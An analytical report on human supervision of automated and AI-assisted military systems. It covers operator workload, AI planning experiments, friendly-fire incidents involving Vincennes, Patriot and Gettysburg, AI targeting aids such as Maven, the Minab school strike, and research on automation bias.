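One person can supervise much larger groups if the machines coordinate among themselves. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and drone operations, describes field studies for DARPA in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

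The number of machines can also change suddenly, as some fail and others arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones flying in a flock. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. They tended to find a clip harder if the one before it had two more drones than if it had the same number. When the flock grew by eight, they identified the missing drone less accurately. The participants were online volunteers doing a very simple task, and software could easily report a missing drone. The result still suggests that a supervisor does not recover immediately when the workload falls.

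### Planning with AI under time pressure

The US Air Force has tested AI to relieve overloaded planners. In the summer of 2025, teams from six companies and one military unit built software that chooses a weapon for each target. An official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone and was about as accurate as they were.

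Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, an officer would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to a single problem. Software this fast reduces the officer's workload only if it also narrows down the solutions, and then the officer depends on it to discard the right ones.

In a second experiment that September, military planners and AI tools drew up whole plans, such as how to attack a distant target or protect a drifting ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the planners, who came from the United States, Canada and Britain, took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The best AI tool's plans were viable 97 per cent of the time, and AI systems could produce plans in under a minute.

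The organisers deliberately made the test hard for people. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran it, told Breaking Defense that the planners had to be stressed (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). They faced unfamiliar problems, such as electronic warfare, after reading about 20 pages of new material. Many became overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered what they had read, whereas the computer, Ohlund said, "does not forget."

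This is good evidence that AI can plan faster and better than people who are stressed and facing unfamiliar problems. It does not show how much of the gap came from stress, since no comparable group of planners worked calmly or on familiar problems. The comparison also sets the best tool's 97 per cent against the 48 per cent for human planners generally. The company behind that tool had cleaned up the briefing data and put it into a form the software could use, and there may be no time to do that in a war. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up these plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning.

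One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A planner still has to find what is wrong with such a draft, perhaps while several other tasks are waiting. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which an automated aid helped people diagnose faults while they did several jobs at once. The aid improved their performance overall, but about half of them followed a wrong diagnosis.

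A commander cannot watch or stop aircraft that are out of radio contact. Until the link returns, the only human control is the instructions the commander gave beforehand. *GURU* also describes an earlier DARPA programme in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation, where the aircraft could carry on with the mission.

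### Automation that adapts to workload

Adaptive automation does more when the operator is overloaded and less when the operator has time to spare. It could in principle prevent both overload and boredom. The regular handovers between operator and machine need not be a problem, at least on simple tasks, since people in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments coped well with them.

The computer first has to detect when the operator needs help. Workload questionnaires come too late, so researchers have tried measuring brain activity, heart rate and pupil size. One group tracked where supervisors of simulated drones were looking and how much time they had left to act. Its software used both to predict when a supervisor was about to let a drone fly into a hazard, and gave a warning. The warnings halved the rate of damage to the drones.

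That is a large effect, but the comparison condition had no warnings. A simple alarm for every drone near a hazard might also have helped, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from tracking the person's attention.

Cummings suggests a much simpler kind of adaptation, software that decides when to show chat messages, and cites research in which holding messages back at important moments made them less disruptive. This would have suited the Tomahawk operators, who answered routine questions while an urgent target waited. It carries little risk as long as the software can tell which messages are urgent.

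Adaptive automation, which gives the computer more control when operators are overloaded, is much easier to justify for routine work, such as sorting messages or planning routes, than for decisions to fire. Suppose an air-defence system switched from asking for approval to firing unless vetoed whenever its crew became overloaded. The switch would happen just when the crew understood the situation least and had the least time to use the veto. It could also cause mode confusion, in which the crew might think the system was still waiting for approval. Where an attack is too fast for human approval, a commander can authorise automatic fire beforehand, within set limits, rather than leave the choice to a workload sensor.

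### Training with deliberate failures

The other remedy is to train crews on automation that goes wrong. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended exercises with "unbriefed surprises". Army investigators had criticised Patriot training for relying on rote drills.

Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, agree but think adding the failures of 2003 to the training scenarios would not be enough. Crews would learn to recognise those failures, but the next war would bring different ones. They recommend teaching "adaptive expertise", the ability to recognise that something is wrong and work out what to do when no drill applies. The Navy had reached a similar conclusion after more than ten years of research. It also found that good decisions depend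 on situation awareness, which marginally skilled operators cannot develop however good their equipment is.

Hawley and Mares warn that operators should neither trust the system blindly nor mistrust it wholesale. Frequent failures in training could make them too mistrustful. Suppose the system fails in one event in ten during exercises but only one in 10,000 in service. Under the assumptions used in the earlier table of rare failures, a crew that kept its exercise habits would catch 78 per cent of real failures, compared with 6 per cent for a crew that had adjusted to the lower failure rate. But the first crew would also intervene needlessly about 130 times in every 10,000 events, or more than 160 times for each failure it caught.

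That drawback might be acceptable if intervening only meant taking a second look before firing, but not if each intervention left a ship undefended against a missile. Crews therefore need to practise quick checks that do not stop the system, and to know how often it fails. Varying the kind of failure from one exercise to the next is probably more useful than repeating the same few.

Existing research supports this approach only indirectly. The meter experiments suggest that varying reliability keeps people alert, but training about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error that bias causes. A better test would train some crews with hidden failures and others without, then expose both groups to a failure new to them. Ideally, that failure would come months after the training, during an otherwise routine watch.

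Armed forces may struggle to provide such training even if it works. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) name three obstacles in the US Army in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*: too little training time combined with the way soldiers move between jobs, the air-defence branch's traditional training methods, and soldiers' motivation to develop as air-defence professionals. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley and Mares watched a unit prepare to test new Patriot software. The unit was completing its training events, but individuals and crews were not reaching the required standard.

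## What happened when air-defence crews faced confusing targets?

Crews in charge of highly automated air-defence weapons have shot down aircraft that posed no threat. The cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied jets in 2003, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg destroyed a US Navy jet in 2024. The crews' problems included automation bias, mode confusion and stress, which researchers have also produced in simulators. The Vincennes crew misread correct data from the computer, but in the Patriot cases the error came from the computer.

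### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's automated combat system, whose radar and computers track many aircraft at once and guide missiles towards them. Aegis recorded its data, so Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the recordings with what the crew remembered.

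The Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with Iran's air force. Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, detected it almost immediately. Military crews sort aircraft partly by identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that aircraft answer with a code to show they are friendly. The airliner was replying with a civilian code, but a sailor reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The recordings contain no such reply from the airliner. The sailor's equipment may have still been querying the area around the airfield, where it could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew also checked an airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

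Several people could have corrected the mistake at this point. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged the warning. Rogers told his superiors that he intended to fire if the aircraft kept coming, and they agreed, provided he warned it first. The crew sent repeated warnings, but most went out on a military frequency that airliners cannot receive.

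Then people in the ship's combat centre began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as an attacking fighter might. But Aegis recorded it climbing the whole time. When Rogers fired, the airliner was about ten miles away, at about 12,000 feet.

The large screens that the senior officers watched did not show the airliner's altitude. An operator had to read it from a small display and compare successive readings to see whether it was rising or falling. The airliner had taken about seven minutes to reach 12,000 feet, an average climb of about 1,700 feet a minute, so two readings ten seconds apart would have differed by less than 300 feet, which is easy to get wrong during a gun battle. Later analysts found another possible source of the error. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US warplane that was descending far away. Anyone who asked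 about the old number would have received accurate data on the warplane instead of the airliner.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had tracked the same aircraft and judged it harmless, but did not challenge Vincennes in time. Fogarty's team concluded that stress and an expectation of attack had probably led the crew to distort the data without realising it. Rogers made the decision and turned the firing key; the computer did not choose the target or fire by itself.

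### Patriot and the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber that was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from US witnesses.

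The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The computer had classified the jet by its flight profile and its failure to answer an IFF query. The software's criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile in use around the world, and a jet descending towards an airfield near the battery fitted them. The board thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

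The battery queried the Tornado in Mode 4, an encrypted IFF mode, and got no reply, most likely because the jet's IFF equipment had lost power without setting off a warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft carried. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although if the whole IFF system had lost power, the jet could not have replied in Mode 1 either.

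The battery lacked those codes partly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, judges that this relay was too slow for the crew to ask headquarters about the track before they had to decide. The board listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, although the crew launched the missile themselves. The board used the word to mean that the battery was cut off in this way.

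The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They believed a missile was about to hit them, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. The Army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the board's words. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the threat had been real, and nothing on the display showed that this classification was less reliable than any other.

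US investigators reached a similar view, finding that the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news release. The British board called the crew "fully trained", but added that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on the specific threats from Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm.

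### Patriot and the F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted each target checked again before launch. Some units put their launchers on standby so that the computer could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April this precaution failed, and a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes these events.

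Electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. At battalion headquarters the tactical director, who oversaw the batteries' engagements, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted them prepared to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor flew towards the false track and turned on its seeker, which found the F/A-18.

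This was a fatal case of mode confusion. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot how that would affect his order. There appeared to be a human in the loop because a person had to act before the weapon could fire, but nobody involved had decided to shoot at that moment. IFF might not have helped either, because neither a real missile nor a nonexistent one replies to a query.

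The tactical director could have prevented the launch by leaving the launchers on standby. Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, and an Army board decided that the director had enough evidence to do so. It recommended a reprimand, which Hawley thinks was unfair and reflected hindsight bias. Hawley was not a neutral judge, since he had by then been warning the Army about automatic mode for over ten years. But he is persuasive on this point, because a person who does not realise that he has ordered a launch needs some of the missile's short flight time to work out what has happened.

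A third Patriot incident killed nobody. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, a crew left their battery running automatically while they took cover, so nobody was supervising it when its radar misidentified a US F-16 as an enemy and targeted it.

### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The jets were about to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, and Gettysburg was responsible for the carrier group's air defence. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe the Navy's investigation. The times below come from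 Air Force Times and are in Greenwich Mean Time.

The confusion began before any aircraft took off. Gettysburg had not taken part in planning that day's strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, and the carrier's air-defence briefing did not reach every unit. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the ship was without Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected, so commanders sent jets from the strike to help defend the ships. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object.

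As the jets came back, some radio messages went unanswered. People on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, while the consoles labelled the two F/A-18s still in the air "unknown". The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft that might have filled the gap was having radar trouble.

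IFF should still have identified the jets, but the ship's IFF system had been failing intermittently for weeks. The people on watch did not know it was failing that night, so they had no reason to discount the missing identification. The crew decided that the first jet was an anti-ship cruise missile. The mistake may have been easier to make because a jet on final approach flies low and straight towards the carrier, as such a missile does.

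The missiles left the ship between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had taken for a missile, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have told Gettysburg to break off, did not do so for almost five minutes. An order in the first few seconds might have stopped the second missile. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

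The investigators blamed Hodges's decision, which they called "neither responsible nor prudent", but they also found that people at several levels could have prevented it. Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. The U.S. Navy also cites a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough when something looked wrong.

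The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025. The War Zone reports that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis software and started 15 training initiatives. The IFF software problem was also found on ships other than cruisers, so better-rehearsed crews elsewhere could have faced the same missing identification.

### The losses of 2026

US forces have also lost aircraft to friendly fire during the war with Iran, but there are no official findings yet from which to reconstruct events in the same way. In March 2026, US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. Sources quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. If they are right, no missile battery was involved. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses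 in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still relied on the command's March statement.

On 4 December an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to a preliminary finding described in Gordon's *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (2026). The pilot survived. The Pentagon has since decided to replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", as Toropin reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026).

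### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems can both fire without a person approving each shot, but they differ mainly in how finely officers can limit that permission. Paul Scharre, who helped to draft the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, compares the two in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Officers on an Aegis ship write doctrine statements in advance, which set how the computer treats tracks of a given speed, height and identity. For example, they can let it fire automatically at missiles skimming the waves and require approval for everything else.

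Patriot's automatic mode was cruder. Hawley describes it as mostly all or nothing, with few ways for operators to influence an engagement once it had begun. It came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer controlled most of the engagement once someone gave permission, which was reasonable when almost anything arriving would be a warhead. Patriot covers lower airspace, which is full of friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles and the Army became very confident in it.

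In 2003 the crowded sky magnified even a small error rate. McCarthy summarises a report by the Defense Science Board, which counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft. The share of engagements that hit friends depends on both numbers:

share = (friendly flights × errors per flight) ÷ (friendly flights × errors per flight + enemy missiles engaged)

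Patriot made two errors in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500, but those errors made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. Many of the flights never came near a battery, so the error rate for aircraft that Patriot tracked was higher than one in 20,500. To bring the share of mistaken engagements down to 1 per cent with only nine missiles to engage, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights. With 900 missiles, the actual error rate would have made that share only 0.2 per cent. A crew in Kuwait in 2003 should therefore have questioned a track that a crew trained for heavy missile attacks could reasonably trust.

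According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board also thought that Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The board noted that designers had built Patriot to withstand heavy attacks and that the Army had trained operators to trust it, although friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy targets by about 4,000 to one. The board knew that Mode 4 IFF had performed poorly in exercises for years, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes it as "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix.

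An experienced Navy captain decides whether an Aegis cruiser fires, whereas relatively junior soldiers staff the Army's Patriot consoles. Army training had also narrowed these soldiers' skills. A briefing by the Army's lessons-learned centre, described in Government Executive, found that Patriot control officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them had "atrophied". The briefing recommended running the systems manually.

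The Navy's approach looks better designed for a crowded sky, but it may not be safer in practice. A captain personally approved the attack on Iran Air 655, and another was responsible for the shots at the F/A-18s. Finely adjustable automation also gives officers more work, because they have to write suitable rules and remember which ones are active. A fair comparison would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each system tracked and how often crews stopped a mistaken engagement. Without those figures, the cases support only the narrower conclusion that Patriot's automatic mode was poorly suited to the 2003 war.

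### Supervised in name, automatic in practice

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air-defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the work that followed. He already had a 1992 paper that warned about the Army's use of automation, and a warrant officer who had investigated the shootings told him it had predicted everything that happened.

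In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes the team's two main findings. The designers had left operators to catch the computer's mistakes without considering whether people could do that job, and the crews had relied too heavily on the computer. Hawley does not put most of the blame on the crews, because they did what the Army had taught them and what their commanders encouraged.

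From this he concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In the Tornado case, for example, the operators had the authority to hold fire and about a minute in which to use it. But to overrule the computer, they needed to know that its criteria were broad, that a friendly jet's IFF could fail silently, and that a descending aircraft might resemble a missile. Without that knowledge, they had no sensible alternative to accepting the computer's classification, so their approval added a short delay without any independent judgement.

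US policy did not prevent this. Hawley writes that it had for years required "positive human control" of weapons such as Patriot, but that nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met as long as there was "a warm body" at the console.

Hawley's argument explains the Patriot cases well. The British board's findings on training and trust support it, as does the Army board's criticism of rote drills. But two shootings cannot show how much training would have been enough. No well-trained crew faced the same false track under the same conditions, and such a crew might also have fired. Hawley himself has become less hopeful about training and is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for supervising a nearly autonomous weapon.

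Gettysburg's crew lacked practice with the carrier group, but they also did not know that their IFF was failing. Even a skilled operator cannot see an aircraft's reply if the software does not deliver it. Skill might have helped them suspect that something was missing, for example by making them ask the carrier how many jets were still in the air.

### What the Army changed

The Army accepted, as Hawley puts it, that "the system is not always right". It increased oversight of decisions to fire and added incidents like those of 2003 to training. Instructors also began teaching soldiers to query the computer for the basis of a track's classification. This should help counter automation bias, since it gives soldiers something specific to check.

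Engineers also replaced the risky practice of leaving launchers on standby with a control called Weapon Safe. According to Armed Forces Journal, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement when it is on. This moves Patriot from level 6 back to level 5 on the ten-level scale. Weapon Safe would probably have saved the F/A-18, because the tactical director wanted to prepare his launchers and did not intend to launch, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because its attackers chose to fire at what they believed was a missile.

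Training changed less. Hawley's team worked with the air-defence school on a demonstration course built around deliberate practice, in which soldiers repeatedly tackle difficult cases with expert instructors. An operational Patriot unit tried it with good results. The Army then let units acquire the extra training equipment but largely ignored the new way of teaching, which the team considered more important. It also continued to rotate soldiers out of their jobs before they became expert. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester warned that Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

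Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not substantially longer, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software when events did not follow the script. Patriot soldiers' ranking of their problems, which Drzymala and colleagues published two years later, supports his account. The Army had made an accidental launch less likely, but there is less reason to think that its crews had become much better at recognising when a target had been misclassified.

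### Would more automation have saved lives?

One could also blame people for most of these deaths and conclude that the weapons needed more automation. Scharre makes this point about Vincennes, which he contrasts with the Patriot shootings. The computer on Vincennes had correctly recorded the climb and the civilian code, but the crew mistook the aircraft for a diving fighter. That attack caused 290 of the 293 deaths in the cases described here. The proportion reflects the size of an airliner more than how often people or computers make mistakes, but it rules out assuming that human control is the safe option.

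It helps to ask what each system would probably have done with the same information if it had been set to fire automatically.

| Attack | What the computer had | Probable result of automatic fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | No launch, if the rules required a descent or a military code |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | A track classified as an anti-radiation missile | The same launch, perhaps sooner |
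| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | A false ballistic-missile track | A launch without waiting for the tactical director's order |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Jets labelled "unknown", with no reliable IFF | Uncertain; a launch if the rules treated such tracks as missiles |

Automatic fire would probably have prevented only the attack on the airliner, and even that would have depended on the rules people wrote beforehand. A navy might hesitate to spare every aircraft that sends a civilian code, because an enemy can send one too. A rule to fire only on descending aircraft could let through an attacker that launches its missile from level flight.

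The argument is much stronger for automation that checks information and leaves the decision to fire with a person. A simple alert could have shown Rogers that his crew were reporting a descent while the radar was measuring a climb. The tactical director needed a warning that "ready" meant "fire". On Gettysburg, software that detected the loss of IFF replies could have warned the watch to stop relying on them. After the Tornado's loss, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a test of each aircraft's IFF after take-off, according to the Ministry of Defence. Either might have saved the crew, who could have followed existing procedures for flying with a broken IFF if they had known it was broken.

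Automatic fire also has benefits. Patriot successfully engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended in 2003, and none caused damage or deaths. Hawley supports automatic operation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm crews who insisted on approving every shot. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, but Iraq fired no more of them at the areas Patriot was defending, so the restriction was never tested.

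## Is a person's approval still a check when AI proposes the targets?

An air-defence crew judges aircraft that are already approaching. Before a planned strike on the ground, staff must find and choose the targets, and software increasingly helps them compile the list. A commander then approves each strike, so a human is formally in the loop. That approval prevents mistakes only if the commander can tell a wrong target from a right one, which is difficult when all the evidence comes from the system that proposed the target.

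### From sensor feeds to a target list

The main American targeting aid is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Its image-recognition software marks possible military objects in data from satellites, drones and other sensors. Maven combines these detections with other intelligence, such as records of known enemy sites, and helps staff rank targets and choose a weapon for each. A commander makes the final decision. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that users plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven in the 2026 campaign to identify its top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons.

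A system that offers a shortlist of targets is at about level 3 on the ten-level scale, and one that recommends a single target is at level 4. Maven does not launch weapons itself, so it is not an autonomous weapon system. But the Swedish research institute SIPRI (2025) points out that systems like Maven and autonomous weapon systems both affect the human role in targeting decisions.

Targeting aids also reduce the number of people involved. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, defence analyst Bryan Clark says that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many planners with different expertise,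 whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its decision. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, far fewer are in a position to notice a mistake.

The few public accuracy figures are old. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's figure was below 30 per cent. Image recognition has probably improved since then, but a program that correctly recognises a building can still be wrong about who uses it.

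Israel has used two targeting aids, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. According to Kahn and colleagues, it used them to generate recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. Sources disagree about how carefully people checked the output. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft repeats a claim from 972 Magazine that people rubber-stamped it in a few seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in The Washington Post, think early accounts of such short reviews were probably wrong. They attribute the results to how much confidence Israeli commanders required before accepting a recommendation. Both explanations could be partly true, and outsiders would need records of the reviews to tell.

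The level of confidence required to list someone strongly affects how many names on the list are wrong. Suppose software searches for 1,000 fighters among 100,000 people. At a low threshold it finds 900 of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, or 990 people. More than half the names on the list are then wrong, although the software has cleared 99 per cent of the civilians. At a stricter threshold it finds only 600 fighters but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, and about 14 per cent of the names are wrong. The commander who sets the threshold therefore largely decides how many civilians will be on the list before anyone reviews the names.

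### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. But by March a preliminary military investigation had found that an American Tomahawk missile hit the school, possibly because of outdated targeting data, according to The New York Times (2026). UN-backed experts later found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime (*UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, The Korea Times, 2026).

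The error fairly clearly came from outdated records. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images taken years before the strike showed a playground, and walls and entrances that separated the school from the compound. Some intelligence analysts noticed these changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) takes this account from Bloomberg, whose sources were officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished investigation.

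Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly alerted users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, people decided to go ahead despite the system's warnings about the weakness that mattered.

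AI's part in the strike is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The officials cited by Chennamkulath also listed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures. Semafor's sources, however, blame people. David Petraeus, a retired general, gave his informed opinion in October that a human had made the final decision, but he was not reporting a finding.

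These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Software that recommends a site because of an outdated record repeats someone else's mistake, and planners working by hand from the same record could also have chosen the school. AI may still have contributed by speeding up the work so much that nobody checked the record. To tell whether it did, we would need to know how long reviewers had, what they looked at and whether a slower process would have caught the error. The answers may be in the investigation report. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the officer in charge submitted a first version in April and that US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, has held it since.

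Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), had five witnesses, who were researchers and representatives of human rights groups. One of those groups, Human Rights Watch, had already addressed the subject in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June. The briefing describes armed forces as rapidly bringing AI into life-and-death decisions, including the choice of targets and weapons and the judgement of how much civilian harm to accept.

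The Minab case supports the witnesses' concern about approval even if AI turns out to have played a small part. Semafor explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. An officer could have spent all day on the target's file and still have concluded that it was a Revolutionary Guard facility.

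One strike cannot show whether targeting aids make such mistakes more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined US strikes in Somalia during early experiments with military AI. Civilian harm increased after the military introduced AI, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against claims that AI had already made strikes safer for civilians, but more strikes or looser approval rules could also explain the increase.

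### Experiments on people who take advice from AI

Researchers have seldom tested how military personnel respond to AI advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a relevant experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was correct.

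People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make soldiers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After adjusting for differences such as age and performance in practice rounds, they estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time, while the comparison group did so 18.2 per cent of the time.

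This is encouraging, but the cadets did not necessarily catch the other 92 per cent of errors. The number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which a participant had already given the same wrong answer as the AI. Someone who already agrees with a mistake has no reason to switch answers, and would approve the strike on a real target list. Similarly, both groups appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but many of these people may have been right from the start.

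The cadets' advantage may not come from their training. They took the test three years after the comparison group, when AI was more familiar, and people who choose a military academy may differ from other students in ways the researchers did not measure. The unadjusted data also contain only 20 cases in which a cadet followed wrong AI advice.

Participants had an easier task than someone who reviews real targets. The analysis used only rounds in which they could see all the features they needed to check the advice. About half the advice was wrong, an error rate nobody would accept in a real targeting aid, and earlier experiments on automation suggest that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

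The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, while the comparison group made almost no distinction. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible when the description is true, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. An officer who trusts an official assurance about a targeting aid therefore depends on the quality of the testing behind it.

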